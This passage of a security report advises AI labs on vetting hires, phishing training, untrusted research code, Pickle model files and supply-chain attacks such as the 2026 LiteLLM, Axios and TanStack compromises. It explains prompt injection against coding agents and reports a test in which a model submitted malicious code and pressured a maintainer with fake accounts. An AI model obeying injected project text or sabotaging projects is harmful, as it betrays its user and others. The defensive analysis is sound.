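A lab should first establish that an applicant is the person named in the documents, because a criminal record check on a stolen name shows the record of the name's real owner, which may be clean. The lab should also confirm that the same person attends the interviews and starts the job. This is harder when all the interviews are remote, so a lab may want to meet the applicant in person at least once before granting access to anything sensitive.

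The separate-channel principle also applies to references. If a recruiter calls a former manager on a number the applicant supplied, the applicant may have chosen who answers. The former employer's switchboard or a published university address is a better starting point. For sensitive jobs, a lab could add the clearance-style checks Gekker and colleagues proposed.

Labs should apply the same identity checks to all applicants for the same kind of job. Singling out applicants by nationality or surname would be unfair and easy to evade, since someone inventing an identity can pick one that attracts no attention.

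Some impostors will get through vetting. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it combines strict vetting with access controls and monitoring for insider risk, as Constantin reported. The access controls and monitoring still work after vetting has failed. A lab can also give new employees limited permissions and expand them as their work requires, which delays impostors with little inconvenience to honest recruits.

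### How far training helps

Many organisations rely on training to protect their staff from deception. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of two common kinds of training at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. One was a compulsory annual online course. The other was embedded training, in which an organisation sends its staff simulated phishing emails and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks the link.

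The trial covered 19,789 full-time employees and ran for eight months in 2023. The medical centre sent each person about one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. It randomly divided the staff into five groups of nearly 4,000. Four groups saw different styles of lesson when they clicked, and the fifth, the control group, saw only an error page.

The yearly course made no detectable difference. People who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. The embedded lessons had a small effect. Staff assigned to receive them were 9.5 per cent less likely to click than the control group (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 per cent). The lessons reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points.

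The content of the email mattered far more than the lessons. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. An attacker who finds a better pretext can therefore raise the click rate by much more than the lessons lower it. Over the eight months, 56 per cent of the staff clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails clicked on the eighth.

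The effect was weak partly because few people paid attention to the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. People who completed an interactive lesson, which made them answer questions about an example, were 19 per cent less likely to click later than people who received one but didn't finish it. The lessons may have worked, or careful people may have been more likely to finish them.

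Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished a static page of advice showed no such improvement. They argue that if carefulness were the whole explanation, both groups should have improved. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so those who finish it may be unusually careful.

Earlier studies often found that training worked well, but many took place in laboratories, where volunteers gave the lessons their full attention, in one case for 15 minutes. Trials in real workplaces have been less encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues with 14,000 corporate employees, which found no benefit from embedded training and some evidence of harm. In a later study, Lain's team found that lessons did no better than emails warning staff of consequences if they failed again.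 Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder. A lab would be wise to send the reminder without the threat, because a threat could discourage people from reporting their mistakes.

These results do not transfer directly to a lab, and the click rates probably overstate how often an ordinary phishing email would succeed against a machine learning engineer. Medical centre staff do different work, and clicking a link is a smaller mistake than handing over a login or running a stranger's code. The medical centre also let the test emails through filters that might have stopped real ones.

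Other differences point the opposite way. The test emails were generic, while a fake recruiter may spend weeks talking to an engineer about her field. The control group also had to take the yearly course, so the trial measured the value of adding lessons to an existing programme, not of training as a whole. The trial recorded clicks but not reports. Training might teach people to report attacks sooner even if it hardly changes how often they click, and that would help a lab a good deal.

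### One mistake among a thousand staff

Even if employees are very careful, an attacker who approaches enough of them will probably fool at least one. Suppose an attacker approaches all 1,000 employees of a lab and has a 0.5 per cent chance of fooling each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that everyone resists is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 99 per cent chance of fooling at least one person, and would fool five on average.

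The 0.5 per cent is an assumption chosen for illustration. It is less than a third of the lowest click rate in the medical centre's trial, though fooling someone completely is harder than getting a click. The same calculation gives these results for other assumptions:

| People approached | Chance of fooling each one | Chance of fooling at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.45% | 98.9% |
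| 1,000 | 0.07% | 50% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% |

If training reduced each person's risk by about as much as the embedded lessons reduced clicking in the trial, the attacker's chance of fooling at least one person would hardly change (second row). To lower that chance to 50%, the lab would have to cut each employee's risk by a factor of about seven, and no training in the trial came close to that.

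The last two rows show why the attacker's choice of targets matters. If only 20 employees have access to something valuable, an attacker with the same 0.5 per cent chance against each will probably fail. But if he can raise his chance to 30 per cent by concentrating on those 20 and preparing a much better story for each, he needs to approach only ten people. TA419's campaign, with its few targets and carefully chosen names, was closer to this pattern than to a mass mailing.

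These figures all assume that people's responses are independent, which is not quite true. A mail filter may block the message for everyone, or the first person to notice it may warn the rest. Suppose the lab's filter stops the whole campaign half the time, and the attacker otherwise has a 1 per cent chance of fooling each person. The average chance per person is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of fooling at least one of the 1,000 falls from 99 per cent to about 50 per cent. Defences that protect everyone at once can therefore reduce this chance more than small improvements in individual caution can.

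Retraining a few gullible employees would not solve the problem either, because the mistakes were spread widely among staff. Across the whole trial at the medical centre, recipients clicked on nearly 13 per cent of the emails, and each person received between seven and eight on average. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, about 64 per cent of the staff would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was a little lower, at 56 per cent, because some people were more prone to clicking than others.

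Sending a message to many people can also help the lab detect the attack. If 1,000 people receive the same message and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the security team is almost certain to hear from at least one of them. Whether that helps depends on how soon the report arrives. An attacker who writes to only one engineer avoids this risk, because nobody else has a message to report.

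## Running research code and models from outside

Engineers get much of the outside code they try from public websites, so there is no sender to check. A lab therefore needs a way to handle outside code safely, whoever wrote it.

### Why opening a project can run it

Programming tools often run code from a software project before anyone starts its main program. An editor may look for mistakes using a checking program that came with the project. A build tool, which turns source code into a finished program, may carry out extra steps that the author listed. A notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code, may run some of that code just to display its contents. The project usually includes the instructions for all this so that everyone working on it has the same setup, but this also lets a stranger decide what runs on an engineer's laptop.

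The developers of Visual Studio Code, a widely used Microsoft editor, at first added a separate warning to each feature that could run a project's code. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, called this a losing battle, because users met many slightly different warnings and every newly discovered weakness required another. In 2021 Microsoft switched to a single question, which asks whether the user trusts the people who wrote the files in a folder.

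Visual Studio Code opens an unfamiliar folder in a restricted mode, according to its current documentation, *Workspace Trust*. The engineer can read and edit the files, but the editor blocks or limits features that might run them, including debugging, the command line, AI agents and many add-ons. Restricted mode gives her time to inspect the project but does not make it safe to use, because once she trusts the folder, the tools can run whatever it contains. The documentation also warns that a malicious add-on can ignore the restrictions.

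### Attackers who pose as fellow researchers

In January 2021, Google's Threat Analysis Group reported that attackers had sent security researchers code projects containing malware. *New campaign targeting security researchers* (Weidemann, 2021) attributed the campaign to a government-backed group in North Korea. The attackers posed as security researchers. They ran a blog that analysed publicly known software flaws, with guest posts by genuine researchers who did not know who was behind it, and promoted their work through several Twitter accounts. After getting to know a target, they suggested working on a flaw together and sent a project. It contained the research code they had promised, along with malware that ran when the target built the project.

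These targets knew far more about malware than most people do. The approach suited them because security researchers exchange code of this kind, and refusing to look at it would have meant refusing to collaborate. But when the attackers posted a video of a supposed attack on Windows, YouTube commenters spotted that it was fake, and the attackers used a second account to insist that it was real. A researcher who looked for opinions beyond the attackers' accounts might have found good reason to be suspicious.

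Turning down the project would not have protected everyone, because several researchers picked up malware just by following a link to the blog. Their browsers and operating systems were up to date, and Google could not explain how they were infected. Weidemann advised researchers to use separate physical or virtual machines for browsing, dealing with other researchers, opening files from outside and doing their own work.

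The attackers seem to have become more patient. Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) describes a later campaign as probably the work of the same group. In that campaign, they talked to one researcher for months about shared interests before sending a malicious file. They also published a free tool for fetching files useful in debugging, which appeared to work but could also download and run any code the attackers chose. A researcher could come across the tool without any contact with them.

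Other groups have used rigged public code in the same way. In December 2024, Datadog Security Labs described a group that sent phishing emails to thousands of academic researchers and published many rigged projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some of the projects posed as demonstrations of known flaws. The group compromised hundreds of people, who Datadog believed included both security professionals and criminals. In July 2026, UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* warned university security teams about a similar set of GitHub projects, where the danger was in the outside packages that the code needed.

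Most of these campaigns targeted security researchers, and none of the reports names an AI lab as a victim. But machine learning engineers also have a habit of running strangers' code. According to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, a fake OpenAI project that stole credentials reached the trending list in 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models.

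### Model files that can run code

Some file formats allow a trained model to run an attacker's program when it is loaded, though an engineer might expect a file made up mostly of numbers to be harmless. Pickle, an older Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding the model. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, and an attacker can add instructions that run his own program. Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF allow only data in a fixed layout, so the file contains nothing to execute.

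Smith and Ingram noted that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024 and that others were still turning up a year later. Updating the software that loads models does not always help. Smith and Ingram pointed out that one popular library added a safe mode but still loaded older files in the unsafe way.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (the pages that hold a model and its files) created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found Pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. An earlier study, *PickleBall* (2025), found that 21 per cent of popular models were available only in Pickle, and that people downloaded these more than 400 million times a month. *DITTO* covered only new repositories, and its figure is lower even though it includes those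 that held a safe file beside the Pickle one. Newer models therefore probably rely on Pickle less than older ones do, but a lab's engineers use both.

Scanners can inspect a Pickle file before anyone loads it, but they raise many false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless models, it flagged 177 of them. Of the 8,859 Pickle files with a valid scan result on Hugging Face, the site had labelled 2,998 (about a third) "caution" and 21 "unsafe". An engineer who sees warnings on a third of files will probably stop paying attention to them.

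Their own scanner did much better, catching all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagging only 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. But most of its alarms could still be false in practice, because malicious models are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 models are malicious and a scanner catches them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would leave the lab with about 70 false alarms to investigate alongside the 10 real ones. PickleScan's rate of 25 per cent would leave it with about 2,500. The perfect detection rate also calls for some caution, because the same team built the scanner and the test set. While building them, the team discovered a type of attack that earlier scanners could not track properly, and attackers may well find others.

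Some models also come with ordinary program code, because a new design may use its weights in a way that standard software does not support. Saving the weights in a safe format does not protect against this code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing platforms. Such repositories made up only 1.7 per cent of Hugging Face's 2.1 million models, but the share is much higher among popular models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face needed permission to run their own code. It also showed in an experiment that tampered model code can expose secrets in private training data, even when the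 training machines have no outside connection.

Loading software generally requires the user's consent before it runs this code, which then has all the user's permissions. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions among developers and found that many misunderstood the request. Some thought they were agreeing only to load a description of the model, and others confused giving consent with choosing a particular version. As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully sandboxed the code, and Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirmed an organisation's identity but not the safety of its files. Automated checks by Siddiq and colleagues found a lot of careless programming but no clear evidence of planted malware, so the risk seems to come from a few bad repositories among tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

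### Coding agents that read the project first

Engineers increasingly leave the first look at a project to an AI coding agent, a language-model program that reads files, writes code and runs commands for its user. In the hypothetical case, the engineer might never open the student's code herself, and instead ask her agent to install it and check whether it reproduces the results he described.

An agent receives a project's text and its user's request through the same channel, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. An attacker can therefore place text in a project that the agent treats as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. The agent usually has its user's permissions, so a misdirected agent can do much of what the engineer could do from that laptop. eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes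 a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, in which a clean-looking project led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through routine setup steps that gave an outsider control of the developer's machine.

Agents also have ordinary software faults. Claude Code prompts users to confirm that they trust a project before it starts work there. In older versions, a bug allowed a project's code to run before the user had answered, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. GitHub rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic fixed it, and users who had left automatic updates on received the fix.

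Cursor, a rival editor built around AI agents, has had similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw, since fixed in an update, that let a misled agent cause code to run outside its sandbox. In July 2026 a security company found that a Cursor feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's own copy of the code could run a project's commands before the user had trusted the project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* notes that Cursor fixed the fault within three days but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. A lab that waits for advisories before updating its tools could have kept using the faulty version for some time.

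Both Cursor flaws involved barriers that users had reason to rely on. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers presented attacks on coding agents from all three companies in August 2026, and that each company responded with fixes or other protections. These demonstrations and repaired faults don't show how often attackers succeed, but they are a good reason to run the agent in a sandbox that the lab controls, with only the permissions it needs for the task, and not to rely on the agent's own trust prompt.

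### Inspecting a project before running it

The engineer should first read the project without letting any tool act on it. She can do this on the website that hosts it or in her editor's restricted mode. She is looking for a reason to stop, such as a project that does far more than its description suggests.

Reading a project's code can give a lab reason to reject it but can't prove that it is safe. The programs in the fake coding tests that Elastic Security Labs found in 2026 worked normally, and no antivirus product flagged them. Dias also pointed out that attackers can use unusual text characters to hide malicious code from someone reading it. Reading a large project carefully might take days, so a lab should ask for a brief review and rely on the sandbox for protection.

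Even a short look at code is annoying when the tools don't work properly. Microsoft's early tests of restricted mode used unobtrusive warnings. Users missed them, thought they had broken the editor, and spent time trying to fix it. Microsoft then switched to a large dialog box that appeared whenever someone opened a new folder, and users complained about the interruption. The current version uses a less intrusive banner.

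Engineers can avoid the question by marking a parent folder as trusted, which also covers everything they save there later. Dias keeps trusted work in one folder and everything else in another. This is sensible, but it fails if someone in a hurry downloads a stranger's project into the trusted folder.

### Running it in a disposable sandbox

If the project still looks worthwhile, the engineer runs it in a sandbox and deletes the sandbox afterwards. The sandbox should contain no credentials and have no connection to the lab's internal network, so that malware has nothing to steal and no other machine to attack. It should also contain no unpublished code or data unless the lab has cut off the sandbox's internet access. Projects that download other software during installation often break without internet access, so a lab can instead allow downloads from a short list of approved sites and close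 the connection before the project runs.

Many engineers already use containers, which are lightweight isolated environments, but settings chosen for convenience can weaken the isolation. When a user connects Visual Studio Code to a running container, it automatically trusts the container's contents, on the assumption that she already does. The risk is small if the container is empty and disposable, but serious if she has given it access to a folder on her laptop that holds her passwords.

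A project that does nothing harmful in a sandbox may still be malicious. The malware Google found in 2023 checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that security analysts often use as a sandbox. The engineer should therefore use the sandbox to limit damage and should not take a clean run as proof that the project is safe.

Engineers' willingness to use a sandbox depends largely on how long it takes to prepare. Suppose a lab has 200 engineers who each try three outside projects a week. If a sandbox takes 20 minutes to prepare, the lab loses 200 working hours a week, the equivalent of five full-time staff. If it takes one minute, the lab loses 10 hours. These numbers are illustrative, but a lab could easily recover the money it spends on a fast sandbox.

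Research code also often needs powerful graphics processors that laptops lack. If the sandbox has none, an engineer with a deadline will be tempted to use the ones in the training cluster, which is about the worst place to run outside code. The lab should set aside some processors for this code on a separate network, even though they will sometimes sit idle.

### Converting models and promoting code

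If the engineer wants to keep a model that comes as a Pickle file, she should convert it to a safe format. Conversion usually means loading the original file, which is the dangerous step, so she has to do it in the sandbox. There she can check that the converted model gives the same outputs as the original, and then take out only the new file. *PickleBall* found that publishers often keep the old Pickle file after converting a model. A lab that copies the whole repository may therefore bring in the unsafe version too.

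Conversion removes code hidden in the file but doesn't change the weights, so a model trained to misbehave will still misbehave. Conversion alone is also not enough for models that come with their own code. The lab still needs software that can use the converted weights, so it must either review the supplied code or write its own. Writing it takes skilled engineers time, especially for a new design.

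Safe loaders are a quicker alternative. They open a Pickle file but refuse any instruction that is not on an approved list. Qin and colleagues reported that one such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, 36 of them from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. An engineer who needs a rejected model can usually switch to the ordinary loader. Siddiq and colleagues found that some developers got around permission requirements by copying repositories and editing the files by hand, or by altering the loading software. These workarounds can leave a lab with private copies that nobody maintains.

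Smith and Ingram recommended checking a model's digital signature or checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This catches tampering on the way from the publisher to the lab. It does not help if the publisher is malicious, and a checksum from the publisher's page offers little protection if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. The lab should also record the exact version it examined and keep its own copy, because a later download may include changes that nobody has reviewed.

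Code should reach the lab's trusted systems only after a second person has reviewed it. Review is much easier if the engineer brings over only the part she needs. If she needs a single function from a project of several hundred files, rewriting it from the published description could be quicker than getting the whole project approved. A coding agent can help with the review, but it will be reading the same untrusted text, so it should work in the sandbox and a person should make the decision.

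Review is the easiest step to skip, because an engineer can copy a few lines from the sandbox into the lab's code. She may do so the night before a conference deadline without thinking of it as breaking a rule. Requiring approval for every change to shared training code would catch some of this, if reviewers ask where unfamiliar code came from. The lab should also have someone on call who can approve urgent requests within an hour or so and keep a record of them. If most of these requests come from people whose projects would not run in the sandbox, the lab should improve the sandbox before blaming the engineers.

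## Controlling software dependencies

An engineer who tries a stranger's project knows she is running outside code, but dependencies bring such code onto a lab's machines much less visibly. In the spring of 2026, attackers tampered with several widely used packages, and two of those attacks reached machines at OpenAI.

### From a maintainer to a lab's machines

A package's maintainer, the person or team who looks after it, uploads each new version to a registry, a public site where anyone can download packages. The main registry for Python, the usual language of machine learning, is PyPI, while JavaScript programmers use npm. When an engineer requests a package, an installer on her laptop downloads it, the packages it needs, and any packages those need in turn. The installer normally takes the newest version of each package unless someone has specified a version.

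Build machines are servers that test a company's code and assemble it into finished programs. They also install packages with nobody watching, and may do so from scratch many times a day. They often hold valuable credentials because they need permission to publish or deliver what they build.

A registry checks that whoever uploads a new version has the right credential, but it generally doesn't review the code before publishing it. Anyone who steals a maintainer's credential can therefore publish malware under a name that thousands of organisations trust, and their machines will install it without the attacker having to deceive anyone else. Some of those machines belong to other maintainers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers can use the credentials they collect from those machines to tamper with more packages, and that the cycle continues for as long as it yields new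 credentials.

An early case in machine learning did not require a stolen account. PyTorch is one of the main frameworks for building and training models, and its developers offer "nightly" versions for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI under the same name as a dependency of the nightly version. The developers kept the genuine package in PyTorch's own index, but the installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so an engineer could type every name correctly and still receive the wrong package. According to Smith and Ingram, the false package collected usernames, files from the user's home directory, and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and tokens.

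### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. According to PyPI, it is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Other AI tools install it as a dependency, so some people have it without having chosen it.

The attack on LiteLLM began on 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for flaws. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their build process, which exposed a token for publishing on PyPI. At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, and soon afterwards a second. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through several other tools. Security researchers link the campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP.

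The malware looked for credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists keys for cloud services, database passwords and the keys that engineers use to log in to other machines. The attackers had uploaded both versions directly to PyPI without changing the public source code, so an engineer could have read that code carefully, found nothing wrong and still installed the malware. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses the case to warn about packages that don't match their published source.

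Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's developers say about 40 minutes. PyPI, which runs the registry, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives a quarantine time of 13:38, almost three hours after the upload.

PyPI's figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes fits the download count best. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and the usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes, of which the malicious versions would make up 46 per cent. PyPI concluded that between 40 and 50 per cent of installations simply took the newest version. There were fewer victims than downloads, since one build machine may download the same package many times.

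The attack might have lasted much longer if the malware had worked properly. Trend Micro reported that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how people noticed it.

### The breach at Mercor

One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI labs. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor confirmed the breach on 31 March and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, noted the next day that Mercor was the first company to publicly acknowledge being a victim.

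Lapsus$, a gang that steals data for ransom, said it had taken about four terabytes from Mercor. Hartman lists the claimed contents as 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages, so it probably had some of Mercor's data, but it had reason to exaggerate the total. Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that its investigation was complete, and teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that the company acknowledged the exposure of sensitive personal data.

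It is less clear how Lapsus$ got in. Early reports pointed to a stolen credential for Mercor's VPN, which lets staff connect to the company's network remotely. Nolan cited researchers who thought TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. This suggests that the LiteLLM malware collected the credential and TeamPCP passed it to Lapsus$, but in early April that was still an inference.

AI labs were most worried about what Mercor knew of their work. The Next Web (2026) reported on 4 April that the breach might have exposed how several labs chose their data and had it labelled, as well as their training strategies. According to Nolan, reports that customers' datasets had leaked were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. At least seven class-action lawsuits followed over contractors' personal data, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces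 Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The damage to Mercor's business was limited. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but was discussing a valuation twice that of the previous October.

None of these reports alleges that anyone stole model weights through Mercor. Data contractors hold something closer to the know-how that RAND calls algorithmic insights, because labelling instructions can reveal what a lab is trying to teach its models. A lab's controls on its own machines don't protect that material once a contractor has it. The lab can require its contractors to control their dependencies to the same standard, and it can share less information with them. For example, a doctor who grades medical answers seldom needs to know which training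 method will use the grades.

### A deceived maintainer

A week after the attack on LiteLLM, malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to communicate with servers, appeared on npm. This time the attackers had spent about two weeks deceiving the lead maintainer in person. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the maintainer's account of how it happened.

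The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing online workspace, which had profiles of supposed employees and other open-source maintainers. They then held a video meeting that seemed to include several people. During the meeting he was told that some software on his computer was out of date, and he installed what he thought was an update. It gave the attackers control of his computer, which they used to take over his npm account. The trick resembled the one in the Contagious Interview campaign, but this victim was useful mainly because so many people installed his software.

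The maintainer's account explained how the attackers had obtained his credential, which had been unclear for a week. Google and the security company Elastic had attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea, separate from TeamPCP. Hartman observed on 1 April that nobody knew how that group had obtained the credential. He suggested it might have come from the large collection TeamPCP had just stolen, but the maintainer's account makes that explanation unnecessary.

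Users began reporting the problem about 40 minutes after the first malicious version appeared. The attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports, but another project member noticed, warned the community and contacted npm. The registry removed the malicious versions at 03:15 UTC on 31 March, 2 hours and 54 minutes after the first upload.

A lab can train its own staff and monitor their laptops, but it can't do either for the maintainers of the packages it uses, and it may depend on thousands of them. It can, however, check which of its most important packages let one person publish a release alone. PyPI recommends that projects require a review before each release, and a well-funded lab could pay for a second maintainer to do those reviews. Maintainers may also face pressure from AI models. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model submitted malicious code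 to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### What reached OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed on 10 April that the malicious version of Axios had run on one of its build systems. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the system was part of the process for signing Mac applications, including ChatGPT. It had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to make malware look like an OpenAI product.

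The company concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate reached the machine. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their applications. It traced the incident to two configuration faults. The signing process referred to an outside component by a label that could later point to different code, and set no minimum age for new packages.

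A second incident, in May, reached employees' devices. TanStack is a family of JavaScript packages for building web applications. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). They exploited weaknesses in the project's automated release process, so they didn't need a maintainer's password or cooperation. Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) notes that the whole team used two-factor login and that nobody fell for a phishing message. The security company Socket suspects that TeamPCP was responsible, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

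OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how attackers infected two employees' devices with malware, got into some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, and took what OpenAI called "limited credential material". The repositories contained signing certificates for the company's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. OpenAI replaced the certificates and other credentials, brought in an outside firm to investigate, and found no sign that the attackers had used the credentials or reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

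After the Axios incident, OpenAI began introducing a minimum age for new packages. The setting would have blocked the TanStack malware, but six weeks later these two devices still did not have it. Large companies normally introduce new restrictions gradually because they can break people's work, but a lab should start with the build machines and the laptops that can reach signing certificates or training code.

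These are OpenAI's own accounts, and a finding of no evidence is only as reliable as the records the investigators had. The admissions of misconfiguration and delay make the accounts more believable, because a company writing only to reassure customers would probably have left them out. As far as is known, neither attack came near model weights. But the TanStack attackers, without writing to anyone at OpenAI, reached an employee's laptop and the code it could open, which is as far as the stranger got in the hypothetical case of the doctoral student.

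### The controls, in order

The lab should begin by fixing exact versions. For each project, it keeps a list of every package, including indirect dependencies, with its version and checksum, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without checksums is not enough. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, used fixed versions and so escaped the attack. The list also has to cover the tools that build the program, which is where OpenAI's signing process had a gap. Fixed versions do not help when someone updates them. An engineer who refreshed her list at noon on 24 March could have recorded the malicious LiteLLM version as the approved one.

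An internal mirror is a server that holds the lab's own copies of packages. The lab blocks its other machines from the public registries, so that every installation goes through the mirror. OpenAI's minimum-age setting had to reach each device separately, whereas a rule on a mirror applies to all of them at once. The mirror's records also show which machines downloaded a bad package. A mirror can prevent a repeat of the PyTorch case if the lab configures it never to fetch certain package names from outside. But it may keep supplying a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it, so someone has to watch for removals and delete the same versions from the mirror.

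Engineers will resent a mirror that lacks the packages they need. The lab can reduce this resentment by automatically adding packages that meet the mirror's rules, and by letting engineers who can't wait use the sandbox.

The next control is to wait before adopting new releases. The mirror hides each version until it has been public for a set time, because somebody may discover in that time that a release is malicious. PyPI suggests this delay to all developers and gives three days as an example.

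Some packages also run a setup script during installation, before anyone uses them. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports that the Axios malware ran this way and that NVISO found it mainly on developers' workstations and in containers. A lab can block these scripts except for packages that need them. Machine learning has more such packages than most fields, because its packages often have to compile code for a particular graphics processor. Blocking scripts also doesn't stop malware in a package's main code. LiteLLM's developers found malicious code there in both versions, and it could have run as soon as someone used the package.

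A build machine that installs outside packages should hold as few credentials as possible. The lab can build a program on one machine and pass the finished file to another, which holds the signing certificate and installs nothing from outside. OpenAI's certificate probably survived the Axios attack because of the order of events, and a separate signing machine would protect it by design. If a build machine does need a credential, PyPI recommends one that expires quickly over a permanent token. Quick expiry matters because attackers can act fast. Hartman cites research by the security company Wiz showing that TeamPCP tested stolen credentials and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of finding ones that worked. Quick expiry helps less if the malware is already on the machine when the credential arrives, as in the TanStack attack, where the attackers extracted a token while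 the release process was running.

Last, the lab can check where a package came from. Some packages carry a signed record of the project and build process that produced them. Checking for such a record could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM versions, which bypassed the project's normal process, but the project adopted the relevant PyPI system only after the attack. The malicious TanStack versions passed the check because TanStack's real release process had produced them. A valid record therefore rules out some impostors but doesn't show that the code is safe.

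### A seven-day wait against three real attacks

A lab could wait seven days (168 hours) before installing any new release. The table compares that wait with how long three malicious packages were available in March 2026. The campaign that compromised LiteLLM also compromised Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, three days later. The times for LiteLLM and Telnyx come from PyPI.

| Package | Date | Time available | Share of a seven-day wait |
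|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 24 March | 2 h 32 min | 1.5% |
| Telnyx | 27 March | 3 h 42 min | 2.2% |
| Axios | 31 March | 2 h 54 min | 1.7% |

The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 on 24 March, so the lab could not have installed it before 10:39 on 31 March. PyPI had quarantined it by about 13:11 on 24 March, six days and 21 hours before the lab could have installed it. A one-day wait would have been enough in all three cases, but the other six days allow for malware that takes longer to find.

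A few hours of exposure can be enough to infect a lab that doesn't wait before installing new releases. If a build machine installs the newest version of LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, it has an 11 per cent chance of doing so within a given period of 2 hours and 32 minutes. With ten such machines, the chance that at least one installs the malware is 67 per cent. With 50 it is over 99 per cent, and large labs run far more than 50 builds a day.

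The wait works only if somebody finds the malware in time. People noticed the LiteLLM malware because their computers crashed, so a lab that waits relies partly on other people being less careful. Security researchers also scan new packages on PyPI without installing them on working machines, and they would continue even if everyone else waited. Still, malware that went undetected for eight days would get past a seven-day wait, and nobody knows how many such packages there are.

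### What the wait costs in security fixes

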